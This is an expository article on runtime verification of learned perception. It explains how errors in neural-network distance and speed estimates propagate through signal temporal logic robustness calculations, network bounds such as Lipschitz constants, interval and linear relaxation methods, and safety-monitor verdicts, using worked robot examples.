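# Error propagation in runtime verification of learned perception

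## What a runtime monitor computes from learned perception

Runtime verification checks a computer-controlled system while it operates. An engineer writes a rule that the system should obey, in a language precise enough for a program to evaluate. That program, the runtime monitor, follows the system's behaviour step by step and reports whether the rule holds. Researchers have built such monitors for cars, drones, robot arms and aircraft. Many of these machines now perceive their surroundings through neural networks, which learn from examples to turn camera images or laser scans into distances, speeds and object labels. A monitor that depends on those outputs works from estimates, and an error in an estimate can change its report.

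Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts runtime verification with model checking, which explores a complete model of a system in advance to establish that a rule holds on all its possible executions. A monitor examines only the execution that occurs, so it can work where no reliable model exists. Maler, in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, explains that exhaustive verification has to show that every behaviour of the system lies within the set the rule allows, while monitoring tests whether a single behaviour does. His everyday examples are a car's speed and fuel indicators and the alarm that sounds when the car gets too close to another. He adds that a useful monitor often has to act early, so if a quantity must stay below a limit, the monitor should raise a flag when the quantity comes alarmingly near it.

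A monitor has to give a verdict partway through a run, often with only part of the system in view. Bollig therefore allows three verdicts: true, false and "?". The monitor may output true only if the rule holds on every execution that fits the observations so far, and false only if the rule fails on all of them. Suppose a system emits ordinary events, then either a harmless event or an error, and then only ordinary events. For the rule "no error ever occurs", the correct output is "?" until the harmless event or the error arrives. With learned perception, the same principle yields the verdicts certified safe, violated and unknown, but the uncertainty now also includes the values of quantities the system has already observed.

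### When a network supplies the quantities

Monitoring a program normally starts from known values. As Maler describes it, developers instrument the program to export the variables that appear in the rule, and a checker reads them. But the distance between a robot and a pedestrian is a physical quantity outside the program, and the robot's software has only an estimate of it.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, write the situation as two equations:

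xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ)  and  oₜ = g(xₜ, wₜ)

The state x contains the real positions and speeds, and it evolves under control inputs u and disturbances v. The observation o, for instance a camera image, depends on the state and on sensor noise w. The monitor receives o but never x. Engineers need the true states to train the network and measure its errors, but those states are not available at run time. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that a rule such as "the gripper is holding the object" needs an extra classifier or detector, which adds its own brittleness and calibration errors.

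*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) surveys monitoring for deep neural networks, with missing ground truth as a central theme. It sorts the indirect ways of catching a perception error into four groups: comparing the output with another sensor, testing it against domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, looking for inconsistencies between frames, and inspecting the activity inside the network. One inspection method records the smallest and largest value that each neuron in a chosen layer takes over the training data, adds a small margin, and flags any later input that drives a neuron outside its range. The survey also shows why a network's own confidence is a poor substitute for such checks. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the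 pictures received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

Detectors of this kind can flag an unfamiliar image, but they don't estimate how many metres off a distance may be. A monitor needs that estimate to check a rule with a two-metre limit. The alternative is to bound the error and propagate the bound through the rule, which requires a rule that evaluates to a number.

### Past-time signal temporal logic

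*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about how real-valued quantities behave over time. A typical requirement, from another of their papers, is that a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300.

That rule depends on future data, so a monitor has to wait before it can decide. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library that generates monitors from STL rules, favours past-time operators for live monitoring because their value depends only on current and earlier data. It also gives a procedure for converting forward-looking rules with a time limit into past-time rules. For example, "every request receives a grant within five steps" becomes "if a request occurred five steps ago, a grant has occurred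 since." The converted rule gives its verdict five steps late.

Hoxha and colleagues use the following grammar, here with the letters H and O ("historically" and "once") that Yamaguchi and colleagues use for the two time operators:

φ ::= μ, or φ₁ ∧ φ₂, or φ₁ ∨ φ₂, or H[a,b] φ, or O[a,b] φ

μ stands for a predicate, a single condition at a single moment. Each predicate has a function h of the state that is at least zero when the condition holds. For example, if the predicate is "clearance is at least 2 m", h is the clearance minus 2. ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". H[a,b] φ means that φ held at every step from b steps ago to a steps ago, and O[a,b] φ means that φ held at one or more of those steps. The grammar has no "not", so the rule's author must build any negation into the predicates.

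Every formula has a Boolean value (true or false) and a quantitative value called the robustness, ρ. The robustness measures by how much the system satisfies the rule (positive ρ) or violates it (negative ρ).

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ | h(xₜ) ≥ 0 | h(xₜ) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both parts are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one part is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
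| H[a,b] φ | φ is true at every step from t−b to t−a | the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) over those steps |
| O[a,b] φ | φ is true at one or more of those steps | the maximum of ρ(φ, ·) over those steps |

Under this convention, a rule is true exactly when its robustness is zero or more. Yamaguchi and colleagues give two example responses of a controller that must keep a signal at or below 1.1. In one, the signal peaks 0.048 below the limit, so the robustness is +0.048. In the other, it exceeds the limit by as much as 0.198, so the robustness is −0.198. A rule's horizon is how far back the monitor needs data to evaluate it. For H[0,4] φ, with φ a single predicate, the horizon is four steps, so the monitor needs five frames including the current one.

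### A robot at a crossing

Hoxha and colleagues test their monitors on a simulated robot that steers towards a goal while three pedestrians converge on a crossing. The monitor receives overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels, which fog, compression or noise may degrade. A smaller version of that scene, with invented numbers, is enough to show the computation. A robot nears a crossing under this rule: in the last five frames clearance d was always at least 2 m, and at some time speed v was at most 1.1 m/s. In symbols,

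φ = H[0,4] (d − 2 ≥ 0) ∧ O[0,4] (1.1 − v ≥ 0)

| Frame | True d | Estimated d | True d − 2 | Estimated d − 2 | True v | Estimated v | True 1.1 − v | Estimated 1.1 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
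| 5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The clearance condition must hold in every frame, so its robustness on the true values is the smallest margin, 0.4, from frame 4. The speed condition needs to hold in only one frame, so its robustness is the largest margin, 0.3, also from frame 4. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the true robustness of the rule is 0.3. On the estimated values, the clearance robustness is 0.5 (frame 5), the speed robustness is 0.2 (frame 4), and the robustness of the whole rule is 0.2. Both calculations find the rule satisfied, and their results differ by 0.1 although one of the inputs was wrong by 0.3. The outer minimum compares metres with metres per second, which makes sense only if the two are put on a common scale. This example treats one metre as equal to one metre per second.

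Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define robustness as the disturbance that a signal can tolerate before the rule changes its truth value. They prove that the estimate computed from minima and maxima never overstates this tolerance. If a signal satisfies a rule with an estimated robustness of 0.2, so does every signal that stays less than 0.2 away from it. In one of their examples, a signal must rise above 10 within two time units of dropping below −10. It barely does so, and a small bounded noise is enough to break the rule. Donzé and Maler (2010) also study robustness in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

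For the robot, the theorem guarantees that the rule holds for any history of clearance and speed that stays less than 0.2 away from the estimates. The true history differs from the estimates by 0.3 in frames 3 and 4, so the guarantee does not cover it, even though that history satisfies the rule.

A monitor allows for this with an error radius r around the estimated robustness. If the estimate minus r is zero or more, the verdict is certified safe. If the estimate plus r is below zero, the verdict is violated. Otherwise it is unknown. With an estimate of 0.2 and a single radius of 0.3, the true robustness could lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, so the robot's monitor has to output unknown. A radius of 0.15 would have given certified safe. The monitors of Hoxha and colleagues compute only the lower end of this range, so they output "safe" or "uncertain" but never "violated".

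### Kinds of error

A fixed offset shifts every estimate by the same amount. A slightly tilted camera might add 0.3 m to each distance, and averaging more frames would not remove that error. Random noise changes from frame to frame. The clearance errors in the example (+0.2, −0.1, +0.3, +0.3 and −0.1 m) look like noise, but they average +0.12 m, and five frames are too few to tell whether they also include a small offset.

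Other errors have no natural size in metres. According to Cheng and colleagues, an object detector can miss an object, report a ghost object, assign the wrong class (a pedestrian becomes a car), or get the size wrong. Suppose that the network misses a pedestrian at 1.5 m and the next nearest object is 6 m away. The reported clearance is then 6 m, even if the network locates the objects it does find to within 0.3 m. A ghost object can make a clear path look blocked. A wrong label can exclude a person from a rule about pedestrians. Such rules need logics that range over detected objects.

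Delay can make a correct estimate wrong by the time the monitor uses it. At ten frames per second, a robot moving at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm between frames. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception runs at that rate and stops detecting an object. If the monitor notices late, the car has kept driving in the meantime, and full braking may no longer prevent a collision. Errors can also enter the data between the system and the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model messages that are lost, reordered, corrupted or duplicated, and ask which rules keep their truth value under each kind of disturbance. Their practical examples include out-of-order messages from the Mars Science Laboratory and gaps in telemetry from unmanned aircraft.

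### Three meanings of a bound

An engineer who writes "the distance error is at most 0.3 m" may mean a worst-case bound, one that holds for every input in a stated set. The monitor's later arithmetic then needs no probability, but the bound is hard to establish for camera images and does not cover inputs outside that set.

The sentence may also be shorthand for a probability based on a model of the error. If errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, then 99.7% of them lie within 0.3 m. Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, guarantees only about 89%. Cheng and colleagues recommend using this more cautious inequality instead of assuming that neuron values are normally distributed, and the same advice applies to distance errors.

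The 0.3 m may instead be a calibrated quantile. The engineer runs the network on held-out data with known true values, sorts the errors by size and takes one near the top of the ranking as the radius. With 99 independent cases and a target of 90%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. This method, conformal calibration, assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the new case must come from the same source as the held-out ones, and the order of the cases must carry no information. Hoxha and colleagues state their goal in similar terms, requiring that, with probability at least 1 − α, the certified lower bound does not exceed the true robustness.

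### What a wrong verdict costs

A monitor gives false assurance when it reports that a violated rule is satisfied, and a false alarm when it reports that a satisfied rule is violated. In the usual arrangement, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, an unverified component runs until the monitor detects trouble, and a recovery mechanism then returns the system to safe, possibly degraded, operation. A false alarm stops the robot unnecessarily, and if this happens often, its operators may start to ignore the monitor. False assurance keeps the recovery mechanism from starting when someone is standing too close to the robot.

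Because of this asymmetry, Hoxha and colleagues count only overestimates of robustness when they calibrate. In the robot's rule, these come from overestimating clearance or underestimating speed.

A monitor can be accurate overall and still certify many unsafe moments as safe. On driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Hoxha and colleagues checked whether a safety-critical condition had held over five frames, which it had in 96% of cases. One of their monitors certified 85.0% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. Yet it also certified 31.9% of the moments when the condition had failed. A far more cautious baseline certified only 1.9% of those moments, but it certified only 30.5% of all moments. The calibrated 90% guarantee held in both cases, but it is an average over all moments, so the errors can be concentrated in the few dangerous ones. Hoxha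 and colleagues call the 31.9% a false-positive rate because their "positive" is a certificate of safety. Ferguson and colleagues write rules that describe unsafe states, so under their convention a positive would be an alarm.

### From the camera to the verdict

In frame 4 of the example, the pedestrian is 2.4 m away, but the final estimate is 2.7 m. The error can arise at several steps. Fog or sensor noise may alter the camera image, and pre-processing, such as denoising, changes the image before the network produces its output. Post-processing then cleans up that output, for instance by deleting overlapping detections that look like duplicates.

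The remaining steps evaluate the rule. The predicate subtracts 2 from 2.7 m to get a margin of 0.7, whereas the true margin is 0.4. The "always" operator takes the minimum over five frames, and frame 5, at 0.5, replaces frame 4 as the minimum. The "and" operator then takes the smaller of 0.5 and the speed part's value, 0.2. Finally, the monitor applies the error radius and issues its verdict.

Monitors differ in how much of this computation the network performs. One of Hoxha and colleagues' monitors predicts the robustness of each time window directly from the images, so the network's errors affect that value directly rather than through the minimum over frames. Kapoor and colleagues use a predicate that measures how close the network's internal description of the current image is to that of a reference image, rather than a distance in metres. In their worked example, an "always" rule has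 margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019 over four frames, and the last frame alone makes the result a violation.

The verdict can also affect the network's next error, because if the robot brakes in response, its next image differs from the one it would have taken had it kept driving.

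## How the network and the predicate scale an error

An error passes through two calculations before a monitor combines any conditions. The network turns a disturbed image into an estimate of distance or speed, and the predicate turns that estimate into a margin. Either calculation can shrink or enlarge the error.

### Sensitivities multiply through layers

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can enlarge a change in its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

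|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

An engineer can measure the size of the change, ‖x − x′‖, as the largest change in any single pixel or as the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The value of L depends on this choice. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe L as a worst-case gain.

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If the first layer enlarges a disturbance of size e to at most L₁ × e, the next can enlarge that to at most L₂ × L₁ × e, and so on:

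error in the estimate ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × e

Under the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, gives the product of these constants for networks of ordinary and convolutional layers. Most of the simple nonlinear functions between these layers have a constant of 1. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

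A toy network with two pixels shows the calculation. It computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

distance = 4·ReLU(z₁) − 4·ReLU(z₂)

With pixel values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, z₁ is 0.9, z₂ is 0.1 and the estimated distance is 3.2 m. If noise can change each pixel by up to 0.1, z₁ and z₂ can each change by up to 0.2, so L₁ = 2. The last layer has weights of 4 and −4, so L₂ = 8. The product L₁L₂ is 16, which bounds the error at 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 m and puts the distance between 1.6 and 4.8 m. Because this range extends to both sides of 2 m, a monitor using it could not certify that the distance meets a 2 m limit.

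The distance can actually vary only between 2.4 and 4.0 m. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, x₁ cancels and the distance equals 8·x₂. When only z₁ is positive, it equals 4·x₁ + 4·x₂. Both expressions change by at most 8 times the disturbance, which is half the bound given by the product. The product is too large because it is computed as if z₁ could fall by 0.2 while z₂ rises by 0.2. But z₁ falls that far only if both pixels darken by 0.1, which leaves z₂ unchanged.

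Every extra layer adds another chance of such a mismatch. If the gain were overstated by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the product would be 1,024 times too large. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) states that, in general, the product of the best constants for two functions need not be the best constant for their composition. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product would be a valid bound for any nonlinear function with a constant of 1, so it does not use the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative.

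Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Engineers can measure the network's steepest slope on sample images, but *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this gives only a lower bound. For the toy network, the slope at the example image gives a lower bound of 8, and the product gives an upper bound of 16.

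### Interval bound propagation

A Lipschitz constant covers every possible image. Bounds for one image and a stated disturbance can be tighter, and interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to get them. It replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper bound. For the toy network:

1. The pixels lie in the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5.
2. Adding the ends puts z₁ between 0.7 and 1.1. For z₂, the smallest x₁ minus the largest x₂ gives −0.1, and the largest minus the smallest gives 0.3.
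3. ReLU leaves the range of z₁ alone and cuts that of z₂ to 0 to 0.3.
4. The lowest distance is 4 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.6 m, and the highest is 4 × 1.1 − 0 = 4.4 m.

The upper end is tighter than the Lipschitz product's because ReLU removed the negative part of z₂, but the lower end is no tighter. After computing separate ranges for z₁ and z₂, the method no longer accounts for both depending on the same two pixels.

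### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps that connection. Instead of a pair of numbers, each quantity gets an upper and a lower bound written as a linear formula in the pixels, so that shared terms can cancel. The weighted sums are already linear. Only a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative needs an approximation. Here z₁ is always positive, so ReLU(z₁) = z₁. Over the range of z₂, two straight lines enclose the ReLU curve:

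z₂ ≤ ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.75·z₂ + 0.075

Putting the upper line into the distance formula gives x₁ + 7·x₂ − 0.3 as a lower bound on the distance. At the smallest pixel values, this is 0.4 + 2.1 − 0.3 = 2.2 m. The lower line gives an upper bound of 8·x₂, which is 4.0 m at x₂ = 0.5.

| Method | Lowest distance | Highest distance | Clearance of 2 m certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 1.6 m | 4.8 m | no |
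| Interval bound propagation | 1.6 m | 4.4 m | no |
| Linear relaxation | 2.2 m | 4.0 m | yes |
| Exact range | 2.4 m | 4.0 m | yes |

ReLU is never negative, so the constant 0 is also a valid lower line for z₂, but using it raises the upper bound on the distance from 4.0 m to 4.4 m. Verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound.

Branch and bound can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If z₂ is positive or zero, the distance is exactly 8·x₂, which is between 2.4 and 4.0 m. If z₂ is negative or zero, x₁ cannot exceed x₂, so both pixels are between 0.4 and 0.5 and the distance is between 3.2 and 4.0 m. Together, the two cases give the exact range, 2.4 to 4.0 m. However, each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

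### What current verifiers can prove

A yearly competition tests tools of this kind on rented cloud machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main-track benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

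One benchmark closely resembles the monitor's problem. A generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. For a given range of chosen distances, the verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a slightly wider range, or find a counterexample. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, but only five numbers control them, so the verifier searches a far smaller space than the set of all possible images. Time limits averaged about 17 minutes per problem.

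The size of the disturbance matters as much as the size of the network. In a benchmark on indoor object recognition, three tools settled 99 of 100 problems, and 93 of their answers were proofs. The camera movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so the results do not apply to a camera that shakes by a centimetre.

Even the best tools can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 2,994 problems overall, and on 14.33% of the problems for one network. The organisers drew 60 problems from these classifiers, weighted towards the hard ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them, and a deliberately simple tool that propagates bounds but never splits cases proved none.

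Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 results, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. Most verification methods model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. A monitor that relied on a wrong proof would give false assurance.

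According to Brau and colleagues, even verifiers that compute only approximate bounds are too slow for a robot that processes ten frames per second. Engineers can run these verifiers on chosen images before deployment, but the monitor needs a faster way to bound the estimate for a new image.

### Networks with a built-in constant

One fast option is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant L is known and small. The monitor can then divide the predicate's margin by L to find how large a disturbance the margin can tolerate. In the toy example the margin is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 m. With L = 8, the condition still holds after any change of up to 0.15 per pixel. With the pessimistic L = 16, the limit is 0.075. The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the network.

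Most such designs give every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. To keep the product close to the network's real sensitivity, designers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Such a layer is equally sensitive in every direction, so the worst cases of successive layers can coincide. In the toy network, for example, the first layer stretches every input by the same factor, √2, and the second has a Euclidean constant of 4√2. Their product, 8, is exactly the network's largest slope in Euclidean terms.

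In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Besides orthogonal matrices, their network uses an operation that shifts parts of the image representation sideways and an activation that takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. Neither can enlarge a disturbance. The network omits attention, the central mechanism of transformer models, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

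This guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the bound guarantees that no allowed disturbance changes the answer. The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for their largest networks on ImageNet, and Ladner and colleagues' figures for two classifiers trained with interval bounds instead of a fixed constant.

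| Network and images | Allowed disturbance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Euclidean length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Euclidean length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Interval-trained, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every pixel | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| Interval-trained, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every pixel | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Within each pair, the network trained for the larger disturbance has lower ordinary accuracy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same trade-off in networks that label every pixel of an image, and uses a setting in the training objective to control the balance between robustness and accuracy.

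The Euclidean radii are smaller than they look. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. A disturbance of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a tenth of a brightness level on the usual 256-level scale. A length of 1 changes each by about two-thirds of a level. The guarantee also covers disturbances of the same length confined to a few pixels, which change those pixels much more.

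These results are for classifiers, whose scores can be rescaled freely. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its answers unchanged and makes both the margin and L ten times larger, so the certificate stays the same. *LiST* (2026) builds its training method on this equivalence. A distance estimator's output cannot be rescaled this way, because it must be correct in metres. Suppose that two foggy images differ by a Euclidean length of 0.5, but the pedestrian is at 2 m in one and at 5 m in the other. A network that gets both right must have an L of at least 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. If its L is 1, its two estimates differ by at most 0.5 m, so at least one of them is wrong by 1.25 m or more. A small L is therefore not desirable in itself, and the achievable value also depends on what the engineers train the network to output.

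### What a bound on the network leaves out

All these methods compare the network's output for one image with its output for a disturbed version of that image. None compares the output with the real distance. If o is the image the monitor receives, o₀ the undisturbed image, d̂ the network's estimate and d the true distance, then

|d̂(o) − d| ≤ |d̂(o) − d̂(o₀)| + |d̂(o₀) − d|

A verifier or a Lipschitz constant bounds the first term on the right. The second term is the error the network makes without any disturbance, and engineers can measure it only against known true distances. Suppose the pedestrian in the toy example stands 1.8 m away. The exact range of the estimate is still 2.4 to 4.0 m and the proof that the estimate exceeds 2 m still holds, but a monitor that treated this proof as proof of a safe distance would give false assurance. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers,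 noting that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees that the answer stays wrong throughout the certified region.

The bound also applies only to the disturbance that the engineer specified. Fog and changes of viewpoint alter many pixels at once, in patterns that a limit of 2/255 per pixel does not describe. Some of the competition's benchmarks use a generator network to produce images with such changes, and the tools verify the generator and the classifier together. On one such benchmark, which covers slanted handwritten digits, several tools settled all 72 problems. A guarantee obtained this way covers every image the generator can produce within the stated settings, but a real image may lie outside that set.

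### From an estimate to a margin

The predicate then acts on the error, and its effect depends on the formula. The clearance margin d − 2 leaves an error unchanged, so an estimate of d that is 0.3 m too high gives a margin that is 0.3 m too high.

Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. For a 20 m gap and an estimated closing speed of 2 m/s, it is 10 s. If the speed estimate may be wrong by up to 1 m/s, the true closing speed lies between 1 and 3 m/s, and the true time to collision lies between 6.7 and 20 s. The collision could therefore come up to 3.3 s earlier than estimated, which is the dangerous direction, or up to 10 s later.

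For a gap g and a closing speed c, the time to collision is g/c, and its slope with respect to speed is −g/c². With a 20 m gap, a small speed error changes the time to collision by about 2.2 s per m/s of error at 3 m/s, 5 s at 2 m/s, and 20 s at 1 m/s. The slope grows without limit as the closing speed approaches zero, so this predicate has a finite Lipschitz constant only over a range of speeds that stays clear of zero.

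Rewriting the condition removes the division. For a positive closing speed, "time to collision is at least 8 s" means the same as g − 8c ≥ 0. The margin is now in metres, and a speed error of 1 m/s always changes it by 8 m. The new form also gives the right answer when the gap is growing. In the example, the margin is 20 − 16 = 4 m, with a range of −4 to 12 m. The monitor still cannot decide whether the condition holds, because rewriting it adds no information.

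The speed error also depends on how the system calculates speed. If it divides the difference between two successive distances by the time between frames, then at ten frames per second an error of 0.1 m in each distance can produce a speed error of up to 0.2 m ÷ 0.1 s = 2 m/s. This bound assumes that the two distance errors are in opposite directions, since equal errors in the same direction would cancel.

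### Inclusion functions

Interval arithmetic is a general method for propagating such ranges through a predicate. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, base their version of STL on inclusion functions, which take ranges for the inputs and return a range that contains every value the original function can produce from them. An inclusion function is minimal if it returns the narrowest such range.

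If a function only rises or only falls in each input, the ends of the input ranges are enough to calculate its output range. Time to collision rises with the gap and falls with a positive closing speed, so its lowest value is the smallest gap divided by the highest speed. If the gap in the example is also uncertain by 1 m, time to collision ranges from 19 ÷ 3 = 6.3 s to 21 ÷ 1 = 21 s. If the speed range includes zero, time to collision has no finite upper bound.

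For more complicated predicates, Baird and colleagues replace each operation with its own inclusion function and chain these into what they call a natural inclusion function. One of their examples is a circular obstacle, where the squared distance from its centre must exceed a threshold. Suppose a pedestrian is between 0.3 m to the left and 0.5 m to the right of the robot, and between 1.8 and 2.2 m ahead. The sideways range includes zero, so its square runs from 0 to 0.25. The forward square runs from 3.24 to 4.84. Subtracting 4, the square of a 2 m limit, from their sum gives a range of −0.76 to 1.09. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the condition is undecided.

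Interval bound propagation applies the same rule to a network. Like natural inclusion functions, it can give a wider range than necessary when an input appears more than once in a formula. The range still contains every possible value, so the extra width may prevent the monitor from issuing some certificates but cannot produce false assurance.

The method also covers uncertainty in the predicate. If a camera's calibration may stretch or shrink distances by up to 5%, the clearance margin becomes a·d − 2, where a is between 0.95 and 1.05. For an estimated distance d of 2.7 m, the margin is between 0.57 and 0.84 m.

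Baird and colleagues tested their logic on data from a miniature blimp, with ranges of ±0.020 m around each position and ±0.075 m/s around each velocity component. The calculation took 0.0073 s per time step, compared with 0.0035 s without the ranges, so it is fast enough for a monitor. They chose the widths to represent measurement uncertainty, and the logic does not check them. If the true position is 0.05 m from the estimate, it falls outside the ±0.020 m range and the guarantee no longer holds.

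### Margins in different units

Suppose a rule requires a clearance of at least 2 m and a time to collision of at least 8 s, and the estimates are 2.7 m and 10 s. The margins are 0.7 m and 2 s. The robustness is the smaller number, 0.7, so clearance looks like the weaker condition. If clearance were measured in centimetres, its margin would be 70, and the robustness would be 2, the margin for time to collision.

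A change of units never turns a positive margin negative, so it does not affect whether the estimates satisfy the rule, but it does affect a monitor that subtracts a single error radius from the margin. With a radius of 0.3, taken from the distance error, the monitor computes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and certifies the situation as safe. Yet with a speed error of 1 m/s, the time to collision could be as low as 6.7 s, which violates the rule.

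Separate bounds for each predicate prevent this mistake, because the lower ends of the two ranges, 0.4 m and −1.3 s, have the right signs in any units. A monitor that uses one radius for the whole rule needs scaled margins, which it can get, for example, by dividing each margin by the largest error the engineer allows for it. The clearance margin becomes 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.3. The error in time to collision varies with speed, so the rewritten form is easier to scale. Its margin of 4 m divided by its fixed error of 8 m is 0.5. After scaling, the allowed error is 1 for both conditions. The smaller margin, 0.5, is less than 1, so the verdict is unknown.

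## How logical and temporal operators pass errors on

Once a monitor has a margin for every predicate in every frame, it combines them by taking a minimum for "and" and "always" and a maximum for "or" and "at some time." Both operations can pass an error on, but neither can enlarge it.

### Why a minimum cannot enlarge an error

Suppose that a₁, …, aₙ are the true margins in a window, that â₁, …, âₙ are the estimates, and that each estimate is within e of the true value. Then for every frame i,

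âᵢ ≥ aᵢ − e ≥ min(a₁, …, aₙ) − e

This holds for every estimate, including the smallest, so the estimated minimum is at most e below the true minimum. Swapping the true and estimated values in the argument proves that it is also at most e above. The proof for a maximum is the same with the inequalities reversed.

Minimum and maximum are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. A sum can change by more. If 17 numbers are each 0.3 too high, their sum is 5.1 too high, but their minimum is only 0.3 too high. Minimum and maximum are also monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.

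Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, prove a finer version of the result. Their argument shows that the error of a minimum lies between the errors in two frames, the one with the smallest true margin and the one with the smallest estimate. At the robot's crossing, the true clearance margin is smallest in frame 4, where the estimate is 0.3 too high. The smallest estimate is in frame 5, where it is 0.1 too low. The estimated minimum is 0.1 too high, which lies between those two errors. The monitor has only the estimates, so it can identify frame 5 but not frame 4. To avoid false assurance, it has to allow for an overestimate in every frame.

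### From single operators to whole rules

The result extends to every rule in the grammar by induction on the rule's structure, assuming that each predicate value the rule uses is within e of its true value at every step of the horizon.

1. If the rule is a single predicate, its robustness is within e by assumption.
2. If the robustness of φ₁ and of φ₂ is within e, so are the smaller and the larger of the two, which gives the result for φ₁ ∧ φ₂ and φ₁ ∨ φ₂.
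3. If the robustness of φ is within e at every step of a window, so are the minimum and the maximum over that window, which gives the result for H[a,b] φ and O[a,b] φ.

Every rule in the grammar is built from predicates in a finite number of these steps, so the bound e holds for every rule and does not depend on the rule's depth or horizon. The same induction shows that the whole calculation is monotone. Hoxha and colleagues add that only the inputs a rule depends on count towards e, so a poor speed estimate does not affect the bound for a rule about clearance alone.

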